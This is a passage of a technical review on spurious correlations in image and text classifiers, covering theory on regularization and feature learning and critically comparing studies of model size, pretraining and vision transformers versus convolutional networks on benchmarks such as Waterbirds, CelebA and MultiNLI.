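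### Stopping early and regularizing

The max-margin result describes what happens after unlimited training, but gradient descent, the usual training method, approaches that limit very slowly. In the simple dataset where the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, Nagarajan and colleagues found that gradient descent still relied on it after long training. They proved that the spurious feature's contribution to the score, relative to that of the core feature, shrinks no more slowly than

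ln(p/(1 − p))/ln t,

up to a constant factor, where p is the majority fraction and t is the training time. Increasing t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only halves this bound.

To test for this effect in neural networks, they built a dataset in which majority and minority examples shared the same underlying images, then copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority examples ten to one. Copying doesn't change the max-margin classifier or add anything new to memorize, yet the networks trained on the copies relied more on the spurious feature. Copying an example ten times is much like giving it ten times the weight, so reweighting should counteract this effect even though it cannot change the minimum-norm solution. This helps explain why reweighting can work before a network fits its data closely and stop working later.

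Regularization can also prevent a perfect fit, but a weak penalty is not enough. Zhai and colleagues showed for regression that a reweighted model differs much from an unregularized ERM model only if the penalty markedly lowers training performance. This is consistent with large reweighted networks benefiting from a strong penalty on CelebA.

### Regularization and simplicity under ordinary training

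For models trained by ERM, regularization can have the opposite effect. Bombari and Mondelli derived a formula for their covariance measure of spurious reliance in regularized linear regression. With many inputs and many examples, the covariance is close to

C = θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ.

Here θ contains the true coefficients, which are zero for all spurious inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. P keeps the spurious inputs and sets the others to zero, I is the identity matrix, and the scalar τ grows with the penalty. At τ = 0, Σ and its inverse cancel, leaving θᵀPΣθ, which is zero because θ gives the spurious inputs no weight.

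For example, with one core and one spurious input, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them, the formula gives C = 0.81τ/((1 + τ)² − 0.81). Reliance is 0 with no penalty, 0.20 at τ = 0.1, 0.25 at τ = 1 and 0.07 at τ = 10. Under a moderate penalty, spreading the weight over two correlated inputs gives a lower penalized loss than putting it all on the core one. A very large penalty shrinks the whole output, including the part that comes from the spurious input. So the preference for small weights behind the minimum-norm argument can produce spurious reliance even when the model memorizes nothing.

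This doesn't contradict the benefit of strong regularization on CelebA, which Sagawa and colleagues found with reweighting but not with ERM.

Bombari and Mondelli also proved that choosing the penalty with the lowest in-distribution test loss can produce a model that relies on the spurious feature. If the core inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there are enough examples, this penalty lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty.

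In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, the core and spurious features are equally easy to learn and differ only in noise. The regression analysis adds a measure of simplicity. A spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as when many backgrounds share the same broad patch of blue. The measure is the largest eigenvalue of the feature's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the feature's most variable direction. When Bombari and Mondelli spread the variation of the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks more evenly over all directions, the models relied on the backgrounds less.

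Very large random-features models behave as if they had a built-in penalty, and its strength depends on the non-linear function applied to each feature. With 2,000 examples, the common tanh function gave a penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly relied on the spurious feature. A more nearly linear function gave a penalty of about 0.005, and the model barely relied on the spurious feature.

Extra size can help in a different regression model. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) studies two groups with the same input distribution but different coefficients linking inputs to outputs. Under ERM, adding random features beyond the number of examples reduced the minority group's error or left it unchanged. In plain linear regression, however, minority error rose as the model grew when the outputs contained little noise. In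 simulated classification, extra random features helped the minority if the angle between the two groups' coefficient vectors was less than 90 degrees and harmed it if the angle was greater.

No core feature works equally well for both of these groups, so the result is not a direct counterexample to Theorem 1. But it shows that the effect of model size on a minority group depends on how the minority's pattern relates to the majority's, and that a conclusion about regression may not hold for classification.

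### Networks that learn their own features

All the theory so far keeps the features fixed, or nearly fixed. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that learns its features by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of examples. The label depends on whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, are equal. Neither input predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn how they combine. A third input is spurious and matches the label except in a minority fraction r of examples. The rest of the d inputs are random.

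Training proceeds in three stages:

1. In each neuron, the weight on the spurious input quickly takes the same sign as the neuron's output weight. From then on, the spurious input pushes predictions towards the correct label for majority examples.
2. The spurious weights grow exponentially. The core weights also grow, but they start with a much smaller push, by a factor of about √d, and remain tiny.
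3. Majority examples reach large margins and produce almost no further gradient, the signal that drives learning. If minority examples are rare enough, the core weights have little left to make them grow.

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, if r shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This holds after as many training steps as the network would need to learn the core feature without the spurious input.

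Memorization plays no part in this result, because the network sees new examples at every step. The result instead explains reliance on the spurious feature by which feature the network learns first. The proof covers a broad range of widths and gives no reason to expect wider networks to do worse.

A network can still learn the core feature when the minority fraction stays fixed. In simulations with 100 inputs, some neurons began to do so after about 500 steps. With a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although other neurons kept the spurious feature. In a simplified analysis of one neuron, the core weight grows at a rate of 2r(1 − r)ln((1 − r)/r), where r is the minority fraction. The rate is about 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so the core feature takes more than four times as long to overtake the spurious one with the smaller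 minority. There is not yet a full proof for fixed minority fractions.

The training algorithm also affects which feature a network relies on. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, on a similar task with a complex core feature and a simple spurious one. A three-layer network trained with SGD relied heavily on the spurious feature. The same network trained with Adam had higher test accuracy, and retraining its last layer recovered more of the core feature and less of the spurious one. The max-margin argument assumes gradient descent, so its predictions may not hold for networks trained with Adam.

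## The case that larger pretrained networks learn better core features

Sagawa and colleagues enlarged their models while keeping the training data the same. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned many different pretrained networks. They measured how well each network had learned the core features by its worst-group accuracy after deep feature reweighting (DFR WGA). The best results came from recent networks, most of them large.

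### The design

They trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on FMOW and 40 on a collection of chest X-rays called CXR-14. The image networks they used included:

- older convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121);
- ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, and two variants of the 50-layer version;
- ConvNeXts from Small to XLarge, pretrained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-22k;
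- vision transformers from Small to Huge, some pretrained with labels and some by self-supervision, which needs no labels (for example, by filling in hidden patches of an image).

Izmailov and colleagues trained all the models by ERM with the same optimizer (SGD), initial learning rate (0.003), weight penalty (0.0001) and data augmentation. Training lasted 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on the other image datasets. They then used DFR to replace each network's last layer with one trained on group-balanced validation images.

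The X-ray dataset required a different score. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature is a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment. The dataset has no known images of healthy patients with a drain, so Izmailov and colleagues could not balance the groups and fitted the last layer on all the validation images. About 95% of the training images show healthy patients, which makes accuracy uninformative, so they used the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. They calculated it separately for sick patients with and without a drain, and took the lower value.

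### The best scores

The table compares the highest DFR WGA on three datasets with that of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the usual network in this field. The ResNet-50 figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, base WGA | ResNet-50, DFR WGA | Best DFR WGA | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 97.2% | ConvNeXt-Large |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 92.2% | ConvNeXt-Large |
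| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 50.6% | ConvNeXt-Small |

On Waterbirds, the better network cut the worst-group error after DFR from 8.9% to 2.8%.

The strongest argument for this position is that the choice of pretrained network affected the quality of the core features more than training methods designed to protect minority groups did. Izmailov and colleagues also trained the standard networks with reweighting and with Group DRO, both of which use group labels. After DFR, neither method improved on ERM by more than one or two percentage points on any dataset. On Waterbirds, for example, the ResNet-50 had a DFR WGA of 91.1% with ERM, 91.3% with reweighting and 89.9% with Group DRO stopped early. Choosing a different pretrained network raised DFR WGA by about six points.

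The evidence is weaker on CelebA. The smallest group in its test set, blond men, has 180 images. If that is the worst-performing group, the 2.8-point gain amounts to about five images. The comparison also favours the best of the 78 models, because its score is set against the average of three runs of one model, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck.

The ResNet-50 baseline is uncertain. Izmailov and colleagues give its DFR WGA on Waterbirds as 91.1% in their comparison of training methods, 92.9% in their discussion of fine-tuning and 94% in their comparison of pretraining methods. Against the highest figure, ConvNeXt-Large gains about three points, half the gain in the table. The nine-point gain on FMOW is harder to explain by such variation, since the highest ResNet-50 figure on FMOW in the comparison of pretraining methods is 45%.

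The X-ray results do not clearly support the view that larger pretrained networks learn better core features. DFR raised the worst-group AUC of a DenseNet-121 only from 68.8% to 71.6%. Networks that did better on the task overall reliably had better DFR scores on the other three image datasets, but not on the X-rays.

The models also rank differently by base worst-group accuracy (WGA). The highest base WGA on CelebA was 51%, from a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, although ConvNeXt-XLarge had higher in-distribution accuracy.

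### Separating size from architecture and pretraining

ConvNeXt-Large has roughly eight times as many parameters as a ResNet-50. It also has a different architecture and was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, before it was applied to Waterbirds. We therefore can't attribute the difference between the two networks to size alone.

The newer networks in the full set are not consistently larger either. AlexNet and the VGG networks are older than the ResNets but have more parameters than a ResNet-50, and VGG-16 has more than five times as many. The best network on FMOW, ConvNeXt-Small, has fewer parameters than AlexNet. It was also the smallest ConvNeXt in the study, because Izmailov and colleagues did not have the resources to train the larger ones on FMOW. Their FMOW result is good evidence for using a modern, well-pretrained network, but it provides little evidence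 about whether a larger one is better.

The next table groups the available comparisons by what differs between the two networks. It includes two pairs of language models, one BERT and one DeBERTa, described below.

| Dataset | Comparison | What changes | DFR WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base to BERT-Large | Size | 73.8% to 76.6% |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Base to DeBERTa-Large | Size, and probably the pretraining data | 82.3% to 84.8% |
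| MultiNLI | BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Base | Architecture, pretraining and text processing | 73.8% to 82.3% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-Large | Size, architecture and pretraining | 91.1% to 97.2% |
| FMOW | ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-Small | Size, architecture and pretraining | 41.6% to 50.6% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt-Large, without and with the extra ImageNet-1k stage | Pretraining | 94.3% to 97.2% |
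| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, random initial weights to supervised pretraining | Pretraining | 56% to 94% |

Changing only the pretraining had at least as large an effect as changing only the model size. A further round of training on ImageNet-1k raised the same ConvNeXt-Large's score by about three points, roughly as much as moving from BERT-Base to BERT-Large. Without any pretraining, a ResNet-50 scored 38 points lower on Waterbirds and 16 points lower on FMOW, but only about two points lower on CelebA, which has far more training images than Waterbirds.

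For the image networks, the published results do not allow comparisons between most model sizes within a family. Izmailov and colleagues plotted every model's DFR WGA, but the symbols and colours show only architecture and pretraining, so readers cannot tell a ResNet-18 from a ResNet-152, or a ViT-Small from a ViT-Huge with the same pretraining. There is no table of the individual scores.

ConvNeXt-XLarge was among the networks trained on CelebA and, unlike the ResNet-101, had higher in-distribution accuracy. But the best DFR WGA on CelebA was ConvNeXt-Large's 92.2%, so we can infer that the XLarge version did no better, despite having nearly twice as many parameters. The benefit of size in this family may level off before the largest model.

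### The MultiNLI series

The clearest figures on the effect of model size come from MultiNLI, a sentence-pair task in which negation words are the spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of BERT and DeBERTa on it for five epochs. BERT is a transformer pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and DeBERTa is a later design that handles the content and position of words separately.

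| Measure | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | DeBERTa-Base | DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR WGA | 73.8% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Base WGA | 66.1% | 70.6% | 80.4% | 81.2% |
| In-distribution accuracy | 82.3% | 84.6% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy at detecting negation | 83.6% | 79.0% | 80.2% | 68.3% |

For the last row, they fitted the new last layer to predict whether the second sentence contained a negation word. This measures how easily the spurious feature can be read from the embedding.

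Within each pair, the larger model had a higher DFR WGA and a higher base WGA, and negation, the spurious feature, was harder to detect from its embedding. This matches what the strongest form of the position predicts, which is that the larger model represents the core feature better and that the improvement does not come from representing everything more clearly.

BERT-Large scored 2.8 points higher than BERT-Base, which is probably more than noise. In a separate experiment with twice as many epochs and a small weight penalty, BERT-Base averaged 72.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the change of settings moved its score by about one point. But the size comparison has no error bars and rests on one pair of models.

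The 2.5-point difference between DeBERTa-Base and DeBERTa-Large may not be due to size alone. The model links provided with the results lead to a multilingual version of DeBERTa-Base and an English-only version of DeBERTa-Large. If those were the models used, the pretraining data changed along with the size. The change in data could account for much of the difference, because a multilingual BERT-Base scored 1.8 points lower than the English one.

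DeBERTa-Base scored 5.7 points higher than BERT-Large and 8.5 points higher than BERT-Base. The 8.5-point gain is about three times BERT-Large's gain over BERT-Base. Among these four models, the newer design helped more than the larger size, though part of its advantage may come from the DeBERTa models' longer inputs (up to 220 tokens, or word pieces, instead of 150).

### One set of training settings

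Izmailov and colleagues reused image training settings that Kirichenko and colleagues had applied mainly to ResNet-50s, and they did not tune the settings for the other networks. They acknowledged that the settings were poor for some vision transformers and expected tuning to improve all the models, especially the transformers. The study may therefore understate how well the largest transformers can do. It is also a weak basis for ranking architectures, such as ConvNeXts against vision transformers.

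Other experiments in the same study fit the earlier finding that training settings matter less for DFR WGA than for base WGA. Five epochs of ERM gave nearly optimal DFR WGA on every dataset, and longer training barely changed it, even where it lowered base WGA. Training a ResNet-50 on CelebA without a weight penalty gave the lowest base WGA of all the penalty settings tested but the highest DFR WGA. These experiments used the standard network for each dataset, so they do not show that a ViT-Huge would be equally insensitive to training settings.

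### A last layer fitted on validation data

DFR trains on held-out images with group labels, which most classifiers don't have. Most methods for protecting minority groups use such images only to choose settings. DFR WGA can therefore overstate how accurate a network would be on its worst group after ordinary fine-tuning. On Waterbirds, ConvNeXt-Large had a DFR WGA of 97.2% but a base WGA of 88.9%.

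All the networks received the same validation images, so this advantage doesn't obviously favour the larger ones. But larger networks often produce longer embeddings. The last layer receives 512 numbers in a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in a ResNet-50. A longer embedding gives the new last layer more information to use, but also more weights to fit from the same few hundred images. DFR WGA can therefore reflect embedding length as well as feature quality.

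The way the groups are balanced also affects worst-group accuracy after DFR. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found large differences between three methods on Waterbirds and CelebA with a Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer: discarding examples from the larger groups, repeating examples from the smaller ones, and giving the smaller ones more weight. Izmailov and colleagues always discarded examples, so their scores can be compared with one another, but comparing them with DFR scores from other studies is risky.

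How the frozen layers were trained also affects the result. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), a ResNet-50 with only its last layer refitted using Group DRO reached 65.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with a published 91.4% for Group DRO. The paper attributes such gaps partly to its deliberately simple feature training and partly to a different evaluation set.

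### Newer networks in several sizes

A more recent experiment comes closer to isolating size. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) applied DFR to four sizes of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained by self-supervision on 142 million images. They adapted the code of Izmailov and colleagues and kept the same kind of last layer. They did not fine-tune the networks on the skewed data, so the scores reflect features the networks learned in pretraining.

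Besides Waterbirds, they used two versions of Spawrious, in which dog breeds are correlated with locations, and two tasks built from MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what appears alongside the main subject. The table gives DFR WGA, except for the eight-animal task, where it gives accuracy on the worst class.

| DINOv2 size | Waterbirds | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many | Cat or dog | Eight animals |
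|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 21 million parameters | 90.4% | 74.9% | 49.9% | 54.5% | 72.0% |
| Base, 86 million | 94.0% | 84.5% | 69.7% | 65.9% | 73.5% |
| Large, 300 million | 97.1% | 89.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
| Giant, 1.1 billion | 96.4% | 89.9% | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

Scores rose on all five tasks from Small to Base and again from Base to Large. From Large to Giant, they rose on three tasks and fell slightly on two. The 3.8-point rise on the cat-or-dog task is about as large as the standard deviation between runs. Most of the improvement therefore came before the largest model, which also seems true for ConvNeXt on CelebA.

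Only the Waterbirds column repeats the original measurement closely. The other tasks had no validation set, so Rammohan and colleagues fitted the last layer on training images. In the cat-or-dog task, every training cat is indoors and every training dog is outdoors, so balancing the groups cannot break the correlation between animal and setting. A low score on this task may therefore mean that the last layer used the setting, even if the embedding represented the animal well.

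Their results also help answer the objection about validation data. Rammohan and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic regression, without group labels, on the skewed Waterbirds training set. WGA was 72.7% with embeddings from the Small network, 84.0% with Base, 89.3% with Large and 92.8% with Giant. Larger pretrained networks did better even when nothing corrected the last layer. The gain from Small to Giant was 20 points, compared with six under DFR.

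The larger networks were not better at finding the bird. Rammohan and colleagues measured how much of the attention in each network's last layer fell inside a box drawn around it. The share dropped from 82.0% for Small to 60.8% for Giant. They then separated the two jobs, using one network's attention to choose a small crop of the image and another network to turn that crop into an embedding:

- With the Small network choosing the crop, WGA on Waterbirds rose from 80.4% to 94.4% as the embedding network grew from Small to Giant.
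- With the Giant network producing the embedding, WGA fell from 94.4% to 89.9% as the network choosing the crop grew from Small to Giant.

The larger networks can fairly be said to have learned "better core features" only in the sense that they gave a more useful description of what was in the crop. Their last-layer attention was a worse guide to where to look.

Networks pretrained on images with captions show a similar pattern under a different correction. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested a method for making embeddings insensitive to the background on Waterbirds-100%, a version of Waterbirds. With CLIP, an image-and-text model, WGA was 90.6% for the Base size, 93.7% for Large and 94.0% for Huge. With the newer SigLIP 2, it was 92.4%, 95.3% and 95.6%. Nearly all of the gain came between Base and Large, but the image patches also shrank from 16 pixels to 14 between those sizes,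 so model size wasn't the only change.

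## Whether vision transformers resist spurious features better than convolutional networks

Izmailov and colleagues trained both convolutional networks and vision transformers, but their shared training settings made the study a poor way to rank the two families. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) compared the families directly. They found that vision transformers pick up a link between the label and the background less easily than convolutional networks do, provided that the networks had enough pretraining data. One might expect the reverse, because a vision transformer has no built-in preference for nearby pixels.

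### Results with ImageNet-21k pretraining

Ghosal, Ming and Li compared three sizes of vision transformer (ViT) with three sizes of Big Transfer (BiT), a family of modified ResNets. In a BiT name such as R50x3, the first number is the number of layers and the second is the multiple of the usual width. They took all six networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned them by ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA, and measured base WGA over three runs. The last column of the table gives the result of a background-swap test on Waterbirds, described below.

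| Network | Parameters | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA grey-hair WGA | Same prediction after background swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 89.3% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | 22 million | 85.5% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 6 million | 71.7% | 88.6% | 77.6% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 million | 80.5% | 89.8% | 92.9% |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 43 million | 77.5% | 89.3% | 92.2% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 24 million | 75.1% | 87.7% | 88.9% |

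On Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 had a worst-group accuracy 8.8 points higher than the largest BiT network, despite having fewer than half as many parameters. ViT-S/16 scored 10.4 points higher than BiT-M-R50x1, which is nearly the same size. The standard deviation between runs was at most about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. Worst-group accuracy also rose with size in both families, even though every network except the smallest transformer fitted all the training images.

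The CelebA task here is to recognize grey hair, not blond hair. Men make up 80% of the 4,010 training images with grey hair, whereas women make up 94% of those with blond hair, so hair color is less strongly correlated with gender in this task. The scores are not comparable with those for blond hair, where a ResNet-50 has a base WGA of about 44%. The transformers led by about 4 points, less than on Waterbirds, whether one compares the largest networks or the two of nearly equal size.

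For the background-swap test, Ghosal and colleagues pasted each of 11,788 birds onto a water background and a land background. Among the images that a network classified correctly, they counted how often its prediction stayed the same on the other background. ViT-B/16 led BiT-M-R50x3 by only 1.0 point. The gap may be small partly because the test averages over all birds, whereas WGA covers only the hardest group. The test may also be easier because the networks had probably trained on many of these birds. The Waterbirds training, validation and test sets contain 11,788 images in total.

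They also tested the fine-tuned networks on landscapes without birds. A network that relies on the background might be as confident about an empty landscape as about a picture of a bird. The AUC for telling the two apart by a confidence score was 91.0% for ViT-B/16 and 59.0% for BiT-M-R50x3, where 50% is chance. On CelebA, with bald men in place of landscapes, the AUCs were closer, at 88.4% for ViT-B/16 and 85.3% for BiT-M-R50x3.

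### The reversal with ImageNet-1k pretraining

The ranking changed when the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has about a tenth as many images. Ghosal and colleagues compared BiT-S, the ImageNet-1k version of BiT, with DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but was pretrained with stronger data augmentation. The table gives WGA on Waterbirds.

| Architecture | After ImageNet-21k | After ImageNet-1k |
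|---|---|---|
| ViT or DeiT, Base | 89.3% | 44.6% |
| ViT or DeiT, Small | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| ViT or DeiT, Tiny | 71.7% | 41.8% |
| BiT, R50x3 | 80.5% | 60.3% |
| BiT, R101x1 | 77.5% | 64.9% |
| BiT, R50x1 | 75.1% | 63.5% |

After ImageNet-1k pretraining, the small transformer trailed the convolutional network of nearly equal size by 16.8 points. Scores no longer rose steadily with network size in either family. DeiT-B scored lower than DeiT-S, and the largest of the three BiT-S networks scored lowest.

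Ghosal and colleagues suggested that transformers need more pretraining data because they lack the built-in locality of convolution. But ViT and DeiT differ in their pretraining recipe as well as their data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the amount of data. The comparison does show that pretraining matters a lot, since the same Base architecture scored 44.7 points lower with DeiT's pretraining than with ViT's. That drop is about five times ViT-B/16's lead over the largest BiT network.

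On the grey-hair task, the ImageNet-1k networks were much closer, with 85.7% to 88.0% for DeiT and 88.3% to 90.9% for BiT-S.

### The reply from ConvNeXt

Izmailov and colleagues responded to the 2022 result by testing a more modern convolutional network than BiT. Their ConvNeXt-Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, reached a base WGA of 88.9% on Waterbirds, practically the same as the 89.3% of ViT-B/16. Across all their models, they saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

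This shows that a convolutional network can match the best transformer in the earlier study, but not that it can do so at the same size. ConvNeXt-Large has 198 million parameters, according to Liu and colleagues, more than twice as many as ViT-B/16. But its images were less detailed. Izmailov and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, while Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned their transformers on Waterbirds at 384 by 384, nearly three times as many pixels.

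The finding of no qualitative difference is weaker evidence, because settings better suited to the transformers might have revealed an advantage for them.

### The journal version

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal and Li, 2023), a revised version of the 2022 study, covers more architectures, including ConvNeXt; Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image; and DeiT-III, a newer training recipe for nearly the same architecture as ViT. The table gives WGA on Waterbirds for three sizes of each family, from smallest to largest.

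| Family | Parameters (millions) | After ImageNet-21k | After ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III (transformer) | 22, 38, 86 | 76.2%, 80.8%, 82.5% | 65.1%, 69.8%, 69.6% |
| Swin (transformer) | 28, 49, 87 | 78.5%, 83.2%, 87.5% | 50.7%, 62.5%, 61.7% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 28, 50, 88 | 69.6%, 74.2%, 76.7% | 63.2%, 67.6%, 66.1% |
| BiT (convolutional) | 24, 43, 211 | 75.1%, 77.5%, 80.5% | 63.5%, 64.9%, 60.3% |

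The ImageNet-21k results are the best evidence that transformers have an advantage. At each size, both transformer families scored 6 to 11 points higher than ConvNeXt. The comparison between Swin and ConvNeXt is especially useful because the two have similar designs and pretraining recipes.

The original gap also depended heavily on the choice of transformer. In the same results, ViT-S/16 scored 85.5%, but DeiT-III-Small, which has the same number of parameters and was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, scored only 76.2%, about one point above the BiT network of similar size. If the 2022 study had used DeiT-III instead of ViT, it would have found little difference between transformers and BiT at this size.

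After ImageNet-1k pretraining, neither transformers nor convolutional networks scored consistently higher. DeiT-III scored higher than BiT at all three sizes, the reverse of the earlier result with the original DeiT. DeiT-III-Small scored 18.4 points higher than DeiT-S, so transformers' poor results in 2022 were largely due to how those particular networks were trained. The journal version concludes that both families have limited robustness when pretraining data are scarce, replacing the earlier conclusion that convolutional networks do better after ImageNet-1k pretraining.

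In all four families, each step up in size raised WGA after ImageNet-21k pretraining. After ImageNet-1k pretraining, the middle size did best in every family, although by only 0.2 points for DeiT-III.

The CelebA evidence about size is less certain because some of the numbers changed between versions of the paper. In the 2022 version, the two smaller BiT-S networks scored 90.2% and 90.9% on grey hair, while the largest scored 88.3%. The journal version gives 84.9% and 83.1% for the two smaller networks, which makes the largest the highest of the three instead of the lowest. The average accuracies of the two smaller networks are the same in both versions.

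ConvNeXt-Base reached only 76.7% after ImageNet-21k pretraining, compared with 88.9% for the ConvNeXt-Large of Izmailov and colleagues. Size probably explains only part of that difference, since ConvNeXt-Base scored just 2.5 points higher than ConvNeXt-Small. The extra round of ImageNet-1k training and the different fine-tuning settings probably also contributed. Ghosal and Li may have underestimated what ConvNeXt can do.

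### Whether self-attention is the cause

Ghosal and colleagues proposed that self-attention itself makes transformers more robust. As their first evidence, they visualized attention in the ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on Waterbirds. They used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each of an image's 576 patches draws on every other patch across the whole network. Patches all over the image drew most heavily on those showing the bird's beak, claws and feathers, even for a waterbird on land.

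The journal version repeated this with the smallest transformer, ViT-Ti/16. Its attention also centred on the bird in majority images, but on the background in minority images. A heat map of the image regions that most affected a BiT network showed the same contrast. In both families, then, focus on the bird accompanied success and focus on the background accompanied failure, so a network with self-attention can still focus on the background. These pictures cover only a few images and do not show that attention caused the correct predictions.

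The DINOv2 results of Rammohan and colleagues showed that attention on the bird is also a poor guide to accuracy across model sizes. The region a network attends to can still matter, since using a small network's attention to crop the image before classification gave higher worst-group accuracy than giving a Giant network the full image on three of their five benchmarks.

The second experiment changed the attention instead of only observing it:

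1. Fine-tune ViT-B/16 as usual, with every patch free to attend to every other.
2. At test time, block each patch from attending to patches beyond a set distance.
3. Leave the class token unrestricted. This is an extra vector that collects information from the patches and feeds the last layer.
4. Reduce the permitted distance and measure WGA and the consistency of predictions after a background swap.

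Both measures fell steadily on Waterbirds and CelebA as the distance shrank. At a distance of 2, the network failed completely on the smallest group. Ghosal and colleagues concluded that global attention is crucial to robustness.

This is stronger evidence than the pictures, but it supports a narrower conclusion. The network was trained with global attention, so blocking it at test time gives every later layer inputs unlike those in training. That disruption could affect the hardest images first, whatever makes the network robust. The experiment shows that this ViT depends on long-range attention, but not that a network trained with local attention would rely more on the background.

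Swin is a better test because it learns with local attention from the start. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, Swin-Base reached 87.5% on Waterbirds, slightly below ViT-B/16 but 5 points above DeiT-III-Base, which has global attention. So global attention is not necessary for a high WGA. The journal version leaves out the masking experiment but still says that self-attention plays a crucial role in directing the network to the bird.

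Two further experiments tested explanations for the advantage other than the attention mechanism. In one, Ghosal and colleagues removed up to 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training set, leaving about five. Both ViT-S/16 and BiT-M-R50x1 got worse, but BiT declined more, to nearly random performance. The researchers concluded that transformers generalize better from minority examples. This conclusion describes the advantage more precisely but does not explain it, since WGA on Waterbirds already measures generalization to minority groups.

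The result also depends on the transformer. Ghosal and Li later compared DeiT-III-Small with BiT-M-R50x1 after shrinking all four groups by the same proportion. With a quarter of the data, DeiT-III-Small scored 63.7% and BiT-M-R50x1 scored 63.1%. With a tenth, they scored 54.9% and 49.3%, respectively.

In the other experiment, Ghosal and Li froze the pretrained networks and trained only a new last layer on the skewed Waterbirds data. ViT-B/16 and BiT-M-R50x3 both reached 68.3%, but ViT-S/16 reached only 35.9%, compared with 62.1% for BiT-M-R50x1. The transformers' lead appeared only when fine-tuning changed the whole network. Embedding length complicates the comparison, because ViT-S/16 gives the last layer 384 numbers and BiT-M-R50x1 gives it 2,048. With the shorter embedding, the new layer correctly classified only 39.3% of the worst group even on the training images.

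Without any pretraining, both families fitted every training image in Waterbirds and failed almost completely on the worst group. Self-attention gave no protection there.

### How fine-tuning settings affect the ranking

In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, changing only the training settings shifted one architecture's base WGA on Waterbirds by more than any gap between transformers and convolutional networks in these studies. A fair comparison therefore needs training settings that suit both families.

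Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers and BiT with different settings. They trained the transformers at a learning rate of 0.03 for 1,000 steps (Tiny and Small) or 2,000 steps (Base), and BiT at a learning rate of 0.003 for 500 steps. With 512 images per step, that is about 53 passes through the Waterbirds training set for BiT, 107 for the smaller transformers and 214 for ViT-B/16.

Longer training can help the minority groups. For ViT-S/16, average test accuracy stopped rising after about 30 passes, but minority accuracy kept improving until about 50. BiT's 53 passes may have been enough if it learns at a similar speed, but the study has no equivalent test for BiT. The description of BiT's settings also doesn't give an image resolution, so the transformers may have led partly because their images had a higher resolution.

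Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, can change the ranking by itself. Ghosal and Li tested several kinds during fine-tuning on Waterbirds. The table compares DeiT-III-Small with BiT-M-R50x1, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Augmentation | DeiT-III-Small WGA | BiT-M-R50x1 WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.2% | 75.1% |
| Mixup (blend two images) | 79.6% | 62.8% |
| CutMix (paste part of one image into another) | 77.6% | 40.8% |
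| RandAugment (random changes to colour, angle and so on) | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| Random erasing (blank out a rectangle) | 72.5% | 75.9% |

The transformer leads by 37 points with CutMix, but the convolutional network leads by 3 with random erasing. Using the same augmentation for both networks therefore does not ensure a fair comparison, because an augmentation that helps one can badly harm the other.

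The effect of augmentation is also hard to separate from other differences between trained models. *Corner Cases* (2025) tested ImageNet classifiers on images with misleading backgrounds and objects of varying size and position. ConvNeXt-Base did best, which the paper attributes to its rigorous training augmentation. But ConvNeXt-Base was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, while the ResNet-50 and the hybrid network in the comparison had only ImageNet-1k, so the larger dataset could explain the result equally well.

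### Comparisons at matched size
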